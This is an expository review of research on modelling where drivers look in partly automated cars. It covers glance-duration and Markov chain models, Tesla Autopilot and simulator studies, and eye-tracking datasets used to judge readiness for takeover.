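# Modelling Where Drivers Look in Partly Automated Cars, and What It Means for Safe Takeover

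## Partly automated driving, driver gaze and taking back control

Driver gaze modelling means measuring, predicting and judging where drivers look. It grew out of research on ordinary driving. In *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2021) trace concern about inattention as a cause of accidents back to at least the late 1930s. Gaze modelling now has a second use in cars that steer and brake for themselves but still need a person to step in. Drivers of these cars may not use their hands or feet for long stretches, and their eyes are then often the best outward sign of whether they could drive. Researchers call the driver's resumption of control a takeover, and the same transfer is called a handover when described from the car's side.

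An invented example shows what a takeover can involve when no chime or message prompts it. A driver is on a motorway at 110 km/h behind a delivery van, and the car is controlling both its lane position and its distance from the van. She is watching the road at first, but after one second she looks down at the centre screen to pick another route. During the next second, a lorry well ahead of the van brakes, and brake lights come on in the traffic behind it. At three seconds she looks up and sees the back of the van, which is now braking too. At four seconds the car has begun to slow, though less sharply than she would like, and she checks the door mirror and sees that the next lane is not free. At five seconds her foot touches the brake pedal, and the automation switches off a fraction of a second later. At six seconds she is driving unaided, the gap to the van is still closing, and she presses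 harder. By eight seconds the gap has stopped shrinking.

### What Level 2 and Level 3 require of the driver's eyes

The car in the example runs at Level 2 of the six levels of driving automation defined by SAE International, a professional association of engineers. The levels range from 0 (warnings and momentary help only) to 5 (the car can drive itself everywhere). At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road all the time and remains responsible. SAE International's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) words this requirement for the general public as "You must constantly supervise these support features". At Level 3, conditional automation, the car drives itself within set conditions and the driver may look away, but the same document states, "When the feature requests, you must drive".

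These instructions reflect how the work of driving is divided between the driver and the system. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE International, 2021) divides driving into subtasks, including steering, speed control, and noticing and responding to objects and events on the road. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed but has only a limited ability to notice and respond, so the driver has to complete that part. A Level 3 system performs all the subtasks while its operating conditions hold.

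SAE International's *J3016* (2018), an earlier edition of the same definitions, illustrates the difference for the driver with a fire alarm, which a person can become aware of without having monitored it. The Level 3 driver has to be receptive in this sense, able to turn to the road when a signal comes. The Level 2 driver has to monitor the road and the automation, and must not wait for a signal. She can still look elsewhere briefly. SAE International notes that drivers ordinarily sample the road often enough to drive competently while they also read signs or tune a radio, so the example driver's look at her screen does not by itself breach her duty. It is difficult to say when such a look has become too long or has come at the wrong moment.

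In a Level 3 car in a motorway traffic jam, the same driver may be reading when the system detects a crash scene that it cannot handle. The system issues a takeover request, which is a signal to resume control, and keeps driving for at least several seconds. In that time she has to look up, find out where the other vehicles are, work out why the signal came, and take the wheel. If she never responds, the car may stop in its lane. She may have to gather all of this information after the signal sounds, whereas at Level 2 she should have most of it before she acts.

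Level 3 has lately become rare in new European cars. BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* (2023) promised German customers that they could temporarily turn their attention from the road at up to 60 km/h. According to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*, BMW charged 6,000 euros for the option and then dropped it from the revised 7 Series, citing limited benefit to customers and weak demand. BMW is still developing the technology, as Padeanu (2026) reports in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*. Mercedes-Benz has shelved its own Level 3 system in favour of one that electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) describes as "Level 2++". SAE International does not define such a level, and the driver has the ordinary Level 2 duty to supervise. Volkswagen, however, has introduced Level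 3 on two models that it will not sell in the West, according to Carscoops' *Volkswagen's Level 3 Debuts On Two Cars The West Will Never See* (2026).

### Takeovers with and without a request

The driver behind the van took over without a request from the car. At Level 2, this is the most important kind of takeover, because the car can request one only for a problem that its sensors and software have detected. If they miss a stopped vehicle or misread a lane marking, no request comes, and the remaining safeguard is the driver seeing the problem. Even a detected fault may leave the driver no time to prepare. ISO and SAE International give the example of a Level 1 system that only steers. When its camera fails, it displays a message and switches off at the same moment, whereas a Level 3 system gives the driver several seconds to take over.

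Unprompted takeovers occur at Level 3 too, where drivers should respond to an obvious failure such as a burst tyre even without a request. Drivers of either kind of car may also take over because they prefer to drive. Research has concentrated on takeovers that begin with a request, and *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024) points out the resulting gap for Level 3.

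A takeover request gives experimenters a fixed moment from which to time the driver's response. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, explain that Level 2 takeovers on real roads have no such common starting point. A driver can press a pedal or turn the wheel while the automation is still on, and the system may switch off only afterwards. In the example, an analyst could start timing when the van's brake lights came on, when the driver looked up, when her foot touched the pedal or when the automation went off, and would get a different takeover time from each. Drivers also switch the automation off to change lanes, turn or stop at a junction, and what they look at beforehand depends on what they intend to do.

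A Level 2 driver may have to act at any time without a takeover request, so a gaze model has to assess the driver continuously rather than at a single moment.

### Fixations, glances and gaze maps

When the driver looked down at her screen, her eyes rested on one point, jumped, and rested on another. These rests, called fixations, last from a fraction of a second to several seconds, and the jumps are called saccades. The eyes drift and tremble slightly even during a fixation, so researchers have to decide how much movement a fixation can include.

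A glance is longer than a fixation and lasts the whole time the eyes stay within one area. Her look at the screen was one glance, perhaps with separate fixations on the map, the list of routes and a button. The international standard for these measurements, ISO 15007, also counts the time the eyes take to reach the area as part of the glance, as Kotseruba (2024) explains in the doctoral dissertation *Investigating and Modeling the Effects of Task and Context on Drivers' Gaze*.

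Researchers count glances by assigning each one to a listed area, called an area of interest. Some areas are fixed relative to the car, such as the mirrors, the centre screen and the windscreen. Others surround something outside, such as the van or a pedestrian, and have to move with it from one video frame to the next.

A gaze map, which needs no such list, shows the probability that a driver looks at each part of a road scene. In Kotseruba's formulation, a model takes a series of *n* colour images from the driver's viewpoint, each *H* pixels high and *W* pixels wide, and optionally a description of what the driver is doing and of the surroundings. It returns a map *S* of the same height and width, with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Dividing each value by the sum of all the values turns *S* into a probability distribution. If the values for the pixels that show the van then add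 up to 0.3, the model gives a 30 per cent chance that the driver is looking at the van. The map covers only what the road-facing camera records, so it usually leaves out the centre screen, where the example driver was looking at two seconds.

### Why gaze is only evidence of attention

Researchers use gaze direction as a stand-in for attention because people see sharply in only a small part of the visual field. Foveal vision, at the centre, spans about 2 degrees and central vision about 5, out of more than 200, so drivers have to look directly at anything they want to examine closely. Attention is overt when it shifts with an eye movement. It can also shift covertly, while the eyes stay still, and eye trackers cannot detect this.

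People notice things they do not look at. Peripheral vision is good at picking up motion, and experienced drivers can keep a car in its lane using it alone. It is poor at detail, particularly where objects stand close together. In an example from Kotseruba and Tsotsos, a driver looking straight ahead may notice a group of pedestrians waiting at the kerb without being able to identify anyone in it. Drivers also respond more slowly to hazards they see only in peripheral vision, so it is a poor substitute for looking directly at them.

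Drivers can also fail in the opposite way, by looking straight at something without taking it in. This is more troubling for takeover, because a camera pointed at the face cannot distinguish it from good driving. When it happens because the driver's attention is on something else, psychologists call it inattention blindness. Drivers talking to a passenger miss hazards in plain view, and drivers on a familiar road pass signs without registering them. Accident researchers classify the resulting accidents as "looked but failed to see". In a typical case, a driver at a T-junction looks towards an approaching motorcycle and pulls out in front of it. In the motorway example, an eye tracker would record the same fixation on the van at three seconds even if the driver were still thinking about her route and had not taken in the brake lights.

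A safe takeover depends on situation awareness, which is the driver's knowledge of what is around the car, what it means and what will happen next. Eye trackers cannot measure this directly. The driver behind the van needed to know that the van was there, that its lights signalled a queue and not a brief touch of the brakes, and that the gap would close before the car had slowed enough. Baee and colleagues (2019) argue in *EyeCar* that a driver must maintain some situation awareness to take over safely, and that models of visual attention could help infer it. The inference is reasonable, since a driver can hardly know what is on a road sign without having looked at it, but it is imperfect because drivers may look at something without taking it in, or remember it after looking away. At six seconds the driver still knew that the next lane was occupied, although she had looked away from the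 mirror two seconds earlier. That knowledge would soon have been out of date. *When Context Dominates* (2026) notes that the demands of the situation and the driver's spare mental capacity also affect a takeover.

### Where a driver will look, is looking and should look

Research on driver gaze deals with three questions: where a driver will look, where the driver is looking, and where the driver should look. They are easy to confuse because the answer to each is a place in or around the car.

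Gaze prediction models estimate where a driver is likely to look from the scene, the task or the driver's goals, without any view of the driver's eyes. In Kotseruba's formulation, the gaze map belongs to the last image the model received, so it describes where a driver probably looks in that scene and does not forecast where the driver will look in the next few seconds.

Gaze estimation measures where the driver is looking. It uses a camera pointed at the face and outputs a direction or an area of interest, such as "centre screen", but no information about the traffic. A driver monitoring system, the sensors and software that judge whether a driver is attentive and issue warnings, needs this measurement to judge attention from gaze.

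Deciding where a driver should look requires a standard, which eye recordings alone cannot provide. A regulator can set one by rule, for instance by requiring drivers to look back at the road within a given time. Researchers can mark the parts of a scene that a driver has to check, such as a bend that a car might come around, though Kotseruba cautions that these zones are partly subjective. They can also use the gaze of drivers known to be attentive as the standard for everyone else.

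Two seconds into the motorway example, the three answers differ. A prediction from the road video would probably mostly favour the van and the lane ahead. Gaze estimation would show the driver looking at the centre screen. She should have been watching the brake lights further ahead. The prediction uses no information about the driver, so it would have been the same whether she was watching the road, reading a message or asleep.

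When she checked the mirror two seconds later, a system that used predicted gaze as its standard could have raised a false alarm. Most drivers in that lane at that moment would be looking ahead, so the system could count her as inattentive for doing what a careful driver does before changing lanes. Gaze estimation would correctly identify that she was looking at the mirror, but not whether she should have been.

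Researchers often treat predictions of where drivers will look as guidance on where they should look. Kotseruba describes the goal as a good estimate of where an attentive driver should look, which a system could compare with the driver's actual gaze in order to warn or guide the driver. However, the models discussed here learn from recordings of where drivers did look, and researchers score them by how closely they match such recordings. These models can serve as a standard only to the extent that the recorded drivers were looking in the right places.

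## How drivers look when the car steers itself

Drivers tend to look at the road less when the car steers for them, and a model of these drivers has to reproduce that. The most realistic recordings come from naturalistic studies, in which researchers put cameras in people's cars and let them drive as they like. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has done this with Tesla owners who use Autopilot, a Level 2 system. According to Carscoops, each car had three video cameras and a recorder for its position and control signals, and together the cars covered almost 500,000 miles.

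### Tesla drivers before and after they switch Autopilot off

Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2020), in *Driver-initiated Tesla Autopilot disengagements in naturalistic driving*, studied moments when drivers chose to take back control. The same team's *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (2021) found that a higher proportion of glances were off the road before drivers switched Autopilot off than afterwards. The period afterwards is an imperfect sample of manual driving, because people who have just taken over often have a reason for it, such as an upcoming exit, and may be watching the road more closely than usual.

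*Visual attention and steering wheel control*, an MIT study of 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing highways, examines what drivers do when they switch Autopilot on. Immediately afterwards, glances downwards and to the centre stack (the column of screens and controls between the front seats) rose above 18 per cent, and the proportion of hands-free driving increased by 32 per cent. The change did not build up during the drive, but it lasted until drivers were about to switch Autopilot off. A model of these drivers therefore needs separate settings for automation on and automation off, rather than a gradual shift between them.

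Morando and colleagues built their 2021 model from 290 occasions on which drivers switched Autopilot off without any emergency. With Autopilot on, drivers made longer off-road glances, and fewer that helped with driving. They looked most often, and for longest, down or at the centre stack, and 22 per cent of glances to those areas lasted more than two seconds. Glances at the road stayed about the same length, so drivers did not make up for the time away by looking ahead for longer.

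Tesla has changed how its cars monitor drivers since the 2020 paper came out. In May 2021, it began using the cabin camera to detect and warn inattentive drivers with Autopilot on, according to the release note in Teslarati's *Tesla activates driver monitoring system*. Its newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), also works away from highways but is still Level 2, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026). In 2025, Tesla made the camera check less sensitive to brief glances away, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla eases driver monitoring system in latest FSD update*. Tesla North's *Tesla Rolls Out Smarter Driver Monitoring With FSD Update in 2026.14.6.7* (2026) describes a 2026 update with more precise gaze tracking and better handling of eyewear.

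How strict the warnings are now also depends on the driving style the owner selects. In tests reported by Tesletter's *Issue 412*, the most aggressive profile, "Mad Max", gave warnings quickly, while "Standard" let the driver use a phone for extended periods. Tesla's *Article 39* page describes a request for exemptions from a regulation, so that the car could stop prompting drivers to hold the wheel wherever it can monitor them visually. Because drivers adapt to warnings, the MIT percentages, which describe Autopilot around 2020, may be too high or too low for Teslas today.

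### Fitting a distribution to glance durations

A statistical glance model reduces hours of recordings to a few numbers from which a computer can generate artificial glances. The first step is to describe how long glances last. An average is not enough, because most off-road glances are short and the rare long ones matter most for safety.

Working in Sweden, Morando, Victor and Dozza fitted mathematical distributions to glances recorded by an eye tracker in everyday driving (*A Reference Model for Driver Attention in Automation*, 2019). They classed each glance as on-path (towards the road ahead) or off-path (anywhere else). Glance patterns depended on whether the automation was on, whether the driver was following another car, and how light it was outside.

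*A Bayesian reference model for visual time-sharing behaviour* (Morando, Victor and Dozza, 2020), a second paper from the same team at Chalmers University of Technology, adds a measure of uncertainty and of differences between drivers. The team used data from ten Volvos driven around Gothenburg in 2014 and 2015 with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, and a lane keeping aid. They studied visual time-sharing, in which a driver's eyes go back and forth between the road and something else. Each sequence had at least three off-path glances, with no look at the road between them lasting more than three seconds. This gave 1,770 sequences from 16 drivers, all recorded in daylight, on straight and fairly open roads, at more than 60 km/h.

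The durations of off-path glances followed a log-normal distribution, which means that their logarithms form a bell curve, with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. In manual driving, *μ* was −0.19 and *σ* was 0.50, so the median glance lasted exp(−0.19), or 0.83 seconds. The logarithm of two seconds is 0.69, which is (0.69 + 0.19) / 0.50 = 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the distribution puts about 4 per cent of glances over two seconds. With both assistance systems on, *μ* was −0.16 and *σ* was 0.52, which gives a median of 0.85 seconds and about 5 per cent of glances over two seconds.

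For on-path glances, the team used a different skewed curve, the inverse Gaussian, and cut it off at three seconds because longer glances did not count as time-sharing.

### Letting drivers differ

Some people habitually look away for longer than others, and a model that ignores this will simulate identical drivers. The Chalmers team used a mixed model, which gives each driver a personal adjustment to the group's *μ*. In manual driving, these adjustments had a standard deviation of 0.11. A driver one standard deviation above the group would have a median off-path glance of 0.92 seconds, and about 6 per cent of their glances would exceed two seconds. A driver one standard deviation below would have a median of 0.74 seconds, with about 2 per cent exceeding two seconds. The gap between these two drivers is much larger than the gap between manual and assisted driving.

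The model is Bayesian, so it gives each quantity a range of plausible values with probabilities attached. It starts with deliberately vague assumptions about *μ*, *σ* and the drivers' adjustments, then updates them with the recorded glances. If a driver contributed few glances, the estimate for that driver moves towards the group's. This suits naturalistic data, in which some people drive with automation for hours and others hardly use it. The best estimate of the difference in median off-path glance between assisted and manual driving was 0.02 seconds, with a 95 per cent probability range of −0.07 to 0.12 seconds.

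Drivers looked at the road about 50 per cent of the time during time-sharing, compared with about 80 per cent in routine driving as a whole. The time-sharing figure was almost the same in manual driving (49 per cent) and with assistance (48 per cent). This conflicts less with the Tesla findings than it seems to, because the comparison starts from sequences in which drivers were already looking back and forth, so it cannot show whether automation makes them do this more often. Also, only two of the 16 drivers appeared in both groups. *Drivers’ response to attentional demand in automated driving* (Morando, 2019), the doctoral thesis that includes both Chalmers papers, concludes that drivers generally looked less at the road ahead with assistance on.

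### A two-area Markov chain worked by hand

Researchers often use a Markov chain to model where the eyes go next, which glance durations don't show. The states are areas of interest, and the probability of looking at each one next depends only on the area the person is looking at now. *Advanced statistical methods for eye movement analysis and modeling* (2015) describes how researchers estimate these probabilities by counting recorded moves between areas, then use them to generate artificial scan paths.

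The simplest case has two areas, the road and everywhere else. Suppose that a model updates a driver's gaze every half second with these invented probabilities:

| Looking now at | Road, half a second later | Elsewhere, half a second later |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Elsewhere | 0.4 | 0.6 |

A driver who starts with her eyes on the road has a 0.9 chance of looking at it after one step. After two steps, the chance is 0.9 × 0.9 (she stayed) plus 0.1 × 0.4 (she left and came back), which is 0.85. It falls to 0.825 after three steps and 0.8125 after four. If she starts by looking elsewhere, the chance rises from 0 to 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75 over the same four steps. Both series approach 0.8.

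We can also solve directly for the limit *r*, the long-run share of time spent looking at the road. Once the share settles, another step does not change it, so *r* = 0.9*r* + 0.4(1 − *r*), which gives 0.5*r* = 0.4 and *r* = 0.8. In general, the long-run share is the chance of looking back divided by the sum of the chances of looking away and looking back. If the chance of looking away rose from 0.1 to 0.4, the share would fall to 0.5, close to the Chalmers figure for time-sharing.

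Drivers who spend the same share of their time looking at the road can behave very differently. With the probabilities in the table, a driver's looks at the road last 5 seconds on average and her looks elsewhere last 1.25 seconds. A second driver, half as likely to look away and half as likely to look back, would also spend 80 per cent of her time looking at the road, but her average look elsewhere would last 2.5 seconds. A safety assessment based only on the share would rate the two drivers the same.

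This simple chain also has no memory, so in the model a driver who has been looking at a screen for five seconds is no more likely to look up than one who has just glanced down. It also makes the shortest glances the most common, whereas the Chalmers curve for real off-path glances in manual driving peaks at about 0.6 seconds. MIT's Autopilot model avoids the problem by using separate Bayesian mixed models for glance durations and transitions.

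To simulate a driver with such a model, a computer first draws that driver's adjustments, so some simulated drivers may be more prone to long glances than others. It then draws a duration for a glance at the road, uses the transition probabilities to choose the next area, draws a duration for that area, and repeats. Engineers can run thousands of these drivers through a simulated hazard, such as a van braking ahead, and count how many are looking away from the road when it begins.

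### Gaze transitions in Level 3 and Level 2 simulators

Describing where drivers look in a real car takes many more than two areas. *Markov Chain Analysis of Gaze Transitions* (Pardo, Gonçalves, Li and five co-authors, 2024) uses ten in a simulator study of Level 3 driving. Each of the 46 participants took three automated drives of about 13 minutes through recorded city, motorway and suburban traffic. On one drive they had nothing else to do. On the others they watched a television programme of their choice on a phone or on a simulated head-up display, which laid a partly transparent picture over the view of the road. The researchers told them to watch as they normally would, but to remember that they might have to take over.

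The programme most clearly affected where drivers looked after the centre screen, which showed the road ahead. Without a programme, 27.5 per cent of gaze shifts from that screen went outside the nine named areas. This rose to 47.2 per cent with the head-up display and 66 per cent with the phone. Most people held the phone near the steering wheel or on their lap, which both counted as outside the named areas, so they were probably looking at the phone in many of these cases. Drivers with a phone were also less likely to look back at the road after looking elsewhere. After the navigation display, they looked at the centre screen next 37.9 per cent of the time, compared with 69.8 per cent without a programme.

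The head-up display showed the programme on the centre screen, so the eye tracker would record a driver watching it as looking at the road. This may explain why the display seemed to do much better, with drivers returning to the centre screen from most areas about as often as they did with no programme. Other transitions suggest that many drivers were watching the programme. Moves from the centre to the left-hand screen, which showed the scene on that side, fell from 16.1 to 8.9 per cent, and moves to the right-hand screen fell from 18.6 to 9.7 per cent. Pardo and colleagues conclude that the display kept drivers' eyes near the road but reduced the checks that help them find hazards.

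Gaze transitions can also change when drivers have no second task. In *Supervisory Gaze Behaviour Under Different Automation Durations in Level 2 Driving*, Chouchane, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 43 people supervise a simulated Level 2 car for either 5 or 15 minutes. The 15-minute group made fewer gaze transitions from the mirrors back to the centre of the road and reacted more slowly to a takeover request at the end. The team interprets this as a gradual weakening of the way drivers organise their supervision. The evidence that the weakening is gradual is thin, because the study compared only two durations and each person experienced only one.

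### Separating the effect of steering from the effect of the view

An automated car usually takes a slightly different path from the one its driver would have taken, so the driver sees a different scene. A change in gaze could come from the different scene or from no longer having to steer. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2021), in *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving*, separated these causes by replaying people's own driving to them. Participants steered around a simulated oval track at 8 metres per second. On some later stretches the car steered itself along a path the participant had driven earlier, and on others it followed a path that was the same for everyone.

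The researchers measured how far ahead people looked by the time the car would need to reach the point they were looking at. People typically looked 2.0 seconds ahead in manual driving, 2.17 seconds in the replays and 2.22 seconds on the standard path. At the car's speed, automation moved the gaze point forward by only about a metre and a half. In all conditions, people followed the curve in a similar way. They fixed on a point on the path ahead, tracked it briefly as it came closer, then jumped to a new one.

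Taking away the steering therefore does not by itself make drivers stop looking where they are going. Mole and colleagues suggest that a monitoring system could treat departures from the normal gaze pattern for steering as a possible sign that a driver has stopped supervising. That would be harder in a real car, because their track had only grass and white lines to look at, and participants kept their hands on the wheel as if they were steering.

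Traffic shifts drivers' gaze much more. In *What Attracts the Driver's Eye?*, Eisma, Eijssen and de Winter (2022) showed 20 students two-minute videos of a simulated motorway trip and asked them to imagine they were supervising the car. The students looked at the left mirror just before the car moved into the left lane and while a vehicle was visible in that mirror, and at the right mirror before the car moved back. They looked at the speedometer when the road was fairly empty. Gaze patterns for the same videos differed when the researchers asked people to press a key whenever the speed crossed 100 km/h, or whenever a vehicle was alongside.

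The students watched on a desktop monitor and could not intervene, so the exact proportions may not hold in a real car. The timing of their looks is more informative, because nearly all the useful looks at a mirror came in a few short periods, which an average share of gaze for each area would not show.

*The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (Cai, Demir and colleagues, 2026) followed 34 people through automated driving, manual driving and the transitions between them in a Level 3 simulator. Participants had no second task. A tablet gave them information about the road and the state of the automation, and prompted them to take control. They looked through the windscreen for a similar share of the time in both modes. They looked at the speedometer about three times as much in manual driving as in automated driving, although the paper's discussion states the reverse.

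The largest changes came during the transitions. The share of time drivers spent looking at the tablet was more than five times as high as in automated driving, and the share spent on the scene outside fell by roughly a fifth to a third. This was partly because the study showed its instructions on the tablet. It is still a warning for anyone designing a takeover request, because a message on a screen draws drivers' eyes away from the road when they most need to see it.

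### Why the findings differ

The result from Cai and colleagues seems to conflict with one they cite from Pipkorn and colleagues (2024), in which drivers directed 75.4 per cent of their gaze to the road in manual driving and only 41.2 per cent in automated driving. Much of the difference between the studies probably arises because Pipkorn's drivers had other tasks, while Cai's were supposed to concentrate on the drive. Experiments that assign a task show where drivers look while doing it, whereas naturalistic recordings also reflect how often drivers choose to take on other tasks.

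An experiment's set-up can also encourage people to look away from the road. The public-road experiment in *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* used a "Wizard of Oz" car, in which a second person drives while participants believe the automation is driving. The participants, all Volvo employees, knew that this person was there as a safety precaution, which may have made long off-road glances feel safer.

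Road and traffic conditions also affect where drivers look. The 16 owners in MIT's engagement study were on free-flowing highways, where looking away is easiest. Morando found that drivers adjusted their gaze to other vehicles and to changes in light whether or not the automation was on. Figures from free-flowing highways may therefore overstate how much drivers look away in dense traffic.

In interviews for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Tesla drivers described becoming complacent with Autopilot, and one account involved driving 44 miles without looking up. The interviews gave no such evidence for the test version of Full Self-Driving. The same paper cites an on-road study by Stapel and colleagues that found no substantial difference in attention between manual and partly automated driving. Self-reports are weak evidence of where drivers look, but people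 plausibly watch a system more closely when they expect it to make mistakes.

That caution can fade with experience. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, studied drivers new to Volvo's Level 2 system, Pilot Assist. After a month they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. Most simulator participants use an automated system for only an hour or two, so they resemble the IIHS drivers in their first week more than in their fourth. By contrast, *Driver Behavior While Operating Partially Automated Systems*, a study separate from MIT's, examined 16 people who used Autopilot daily. Their off-road glances were somewhat like those of people tuning a radio while driving manually, but much more variable.

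### What glance models cannot predict

Glance models work well for questions about large numbers of drivers in conditions like those in the recordings, but they are much less useful for predicting where a driver will look at a particular moment. The models built on durations and transitions use no information about the road, so a simulated driver is as likely to look down when brake lights come on ahead as when the road is empty. The students in Eisma's experiment, by contrast, changed where they looked within seconds of something happening.

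A partial remedy is to fit a separate model for each kind of situation, but some situations have too little data. The Chalmers team had to leave car-following and night driving out of its Bayesian model because it had too few recordings of them. A separate model can't be fitted at all for a road unlike any in the data. At a roundabout, for example, a model built on motorway data would still produce the mirror checks drivers make on motorways.

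A transition matrix has one row and one column for each area, so it cannot predict glances to a display that did not exist during the recordings. Even if a carmaker only moves the speed reading from behind the wheel to the centre screen, the old probabilities cannot predict how many glances will move with it, because they record where drivers looked and not what they wanted to find out. In Pardo's simulator, people watched the same kind of programme on a phone and on a head-up display, and the probability of looking from the road ahead to an unlisted area differed by almost 19 percentage points between the two displays. The researchers could not have calculated either probability from the drive without a programme, so they had to build both displays and record people using them.

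## Collecting gaze data and scoring a model's predictions

Glance models use no information about the road, so their predictions cannot change in response to brake lights. A model that predicts gaze from the scene needs data that match each frame of road video with the point where someone looked. To collect these data, researchers either put eye trackers on drivers or track people's eyes in a laboratory as they watch recorded driving.

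### Recording on the road and in the laboratory

DR(eye)VE is the best-known set of road recordings. Palazzi, Abati and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting the Driver's Focus of Attention*, had eight people drive through towns, countryside and motorways, by day and night, wearing glasses that tracked their pupils 60 times a second. A camera on the roof filmed the road at 25 frames a second. The 74 five-minute drives produced 555,000 frames.

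These people were actually driving, so they had to look where the car was going and check for traffic before turning. But each frame has only one observer, because no two drivers can be in the same place at the same moment. Most frames are also uneventful. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Driver Attention in Critical Situations*, counted an average of one car and 0.04 pedestrians per DR(eye)VE frame.

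Xia's team argued that tracking people's gaze as they drive would rarely capture enough dangerous moments, so they recorded gaze in the laboratory instead. For their dataset, Berkeley DeepDrive Attention (BDD-A), they took 1,232 ten-second clips of cars braking in busy places from a large collection of dashboard videos. Each of 45 participants watched 200 clips while imagining that they were a driving instructor in the passenger seat, and pressed a key whenever they would have warned the student. Each clip had about seven viewers on average, and at least four.

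Having several viewers helps because an eye tracker records only one point at a time, while a busy scene may contain several things that need attention. If two pedestrians step into the road, some viewers will look at one and some at the other, and the combined map shows both. Combining several people's gaze also gives less weight to one person's glance at a tree.

To test the method, Xia and colleagues had laboratory participants watch 200 clips from DR(eye)VE, then showed 32 people online the drivers' gaze maps and the laboratory maps for the same clips. In 71 per cent of 736 trials, the judges chose the laboratory map as closer to where a good driver would look. This supports using laboratory maps to show where drivers should look, but it is weaker evidence about where they do look, because the judges weren't driving either and errors in the original DR(eye)VE maps may have made judges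 less likely to choose them.

Laboratory viewers cannot look at anything outside the camera's view. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2024), in *Data Limitations for Modeling Top-Down Effects on Drivers' Attention*, compared the DR(eye)VE drivers with people who watched the same videos on a monitor for another dataset, MAAD. Both groups looked at similar places when the driver had priority. When drivers had to give way, they often looked far to the side, through the side windows or at the mirrors, while the viewers stayed nearer the centre. At one three-way junction, the driver kept checking the intersecting road, which was mostly outside the picture. The cameras in the datasets the paper examined covered at most 120 degrees, much less than a person's visual field.

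Researchers collect gaze data on crashes in laboratories because they cannot let people crash to record where they look. *DADA-2000* (2019) notes that the dangerous moments in BDD-A did not end in accidents, so its team recorded people watching accident videos. *DiffAttn* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the DADA-2000 dataset has 2,000 such videos from websites, with five viewers for each frame.

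*CoCAtt* (2021) tracked people's eyes while they steered a car in a driving simulator. They had control of the car without being in danger, but the road was artificial.

### Six datasets compared

Two newer sets of road recordings add a camera on the driver's face, so researchers can also use them to train in-car camera systems that estimate gaze. In Look Both Ways, 28 people drove in mostly light traffic. Sharma, Pande and Chakraborty (2026) recorded UD-FSG for *TransGaze-Object* in Kanpur, India, where cars share crowded streets with auto-rickshaws, motorcycles and pedestrians. Their participants were 35 male professional drivers, who each drove for about an hour. EyeCar, which Baee, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2019) made for *MEDIRL*, is a laboratory dataset of rear-end crashes.

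| Dataset | Setting | People | Size | Viewers per frame | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR(eye)VE | Road | 8 | 555,000 frames | 1 | Mostly routine driving |
| Look Both Ways | Road | 28 | About 123,000 frames | 1 | Mostly routine driving in light traffic |
| UD-FSG | Road | 35 | 373,488 frames | 1 | Dense, mixed city traffic |
| BDD-A | Laboratory | 45 | 1,232 clips, about 318,000 frames | 4 or more | Braking in busy places, no crashes |
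| DADA-2000 | Laboratory | 20 | 2,000 videos, about 658,000 frames | 5 | Crashes |
| EyeCar | Laboratory | 20 | 21 videos, about 19,000 distinct frames | 20 | Rear-end crashes involving the car with the camera |

None of the six includes a driver supervising automation. Participants either drove the car themselves on the road or watched videos in a laboratory.

The number of frames in a dataset is a poor guide to how much a model can learn from it, because many frames are alike. Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that in 81 per cent of DR(eye)VE frames, the driver was keeping a steady speed and lane, standing still or speeding up. Turns and lane changes made up no more than 7 per cent of any dataset they labelled. In Look Both Ways, about a third of the frames from these scarce manoeuvres are missing, compared with 16 to 19 per cent of frames in which drivers were only speeding up or slowing down.

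*From Scene to Object* (2026) notes that most gaze datasets do not identify the object a person was looking at. To identify these objects in UD-FSG, Sharma and colleagues used software to draw a box around each vehicle, pedestrian, sign and traffic light. They counted a look at an object if the gaze point fell inside its box or within 10 pixels of it. Only 38 per cent of frames met this test. In the rest, the driver was looking at the background, which includes the empty road.

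### How EyeCar was made

EyeCar's 21 videos come from a naturalistic driving study. Each lasts about 30 seconds, runs at 30 frames a second and shows a rear-end crash from inside one of the cars involved. The videos cover towns and highways, different weather and different times of day, with an average of 4.6 vehicles per frame.

Twenty people, 15 men and 5 women aged 22 to 39, watched all 21 videos. They had driven for 9.7 years on average, and a quarter had experience with a semi-autonomous vehicle. They sat about 60 centimetres from a 20-inch monitor with their chin and forehead in a rest, while a tracker below the screen recorded their eyes 120 times a second. The researchers calibrated the tracker for each person to within 0.6 degrees, well inside the 2 degrees of foveal vision. Participants looked for signs of danger in the videos, watching ten before a five-minute break and eleven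 after it.

Participants had a steering wheel and pedals in front of them, but these controls could not affect the recorded video. The team added the controls to encourage participants to act like a driver who might have to take over from automation, but it also asked them to watch as if they were driving the car, which is a different role.

Baee and colleagues report that EyeCar contains 3.5 hours of gaze data and more than 315,000 frames. These totals count each person's viewing separately: 20 people each watched 21 videos of 30 seconds, which adds up to 12,600 seconds, or 3.5 hours. The frame total implies about 25 frames a second, slightly below the stated 30. At 30 frames a second, the videos contain only 18,900 distinct frames. The team's comparison table lists EyeCar's 315,000 frames beside 318,000 for BDD-A, but the BDD-A figure counts each frame once. Counted the same way, EyeCar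 is about a seventeenth of the size of BDD-A.

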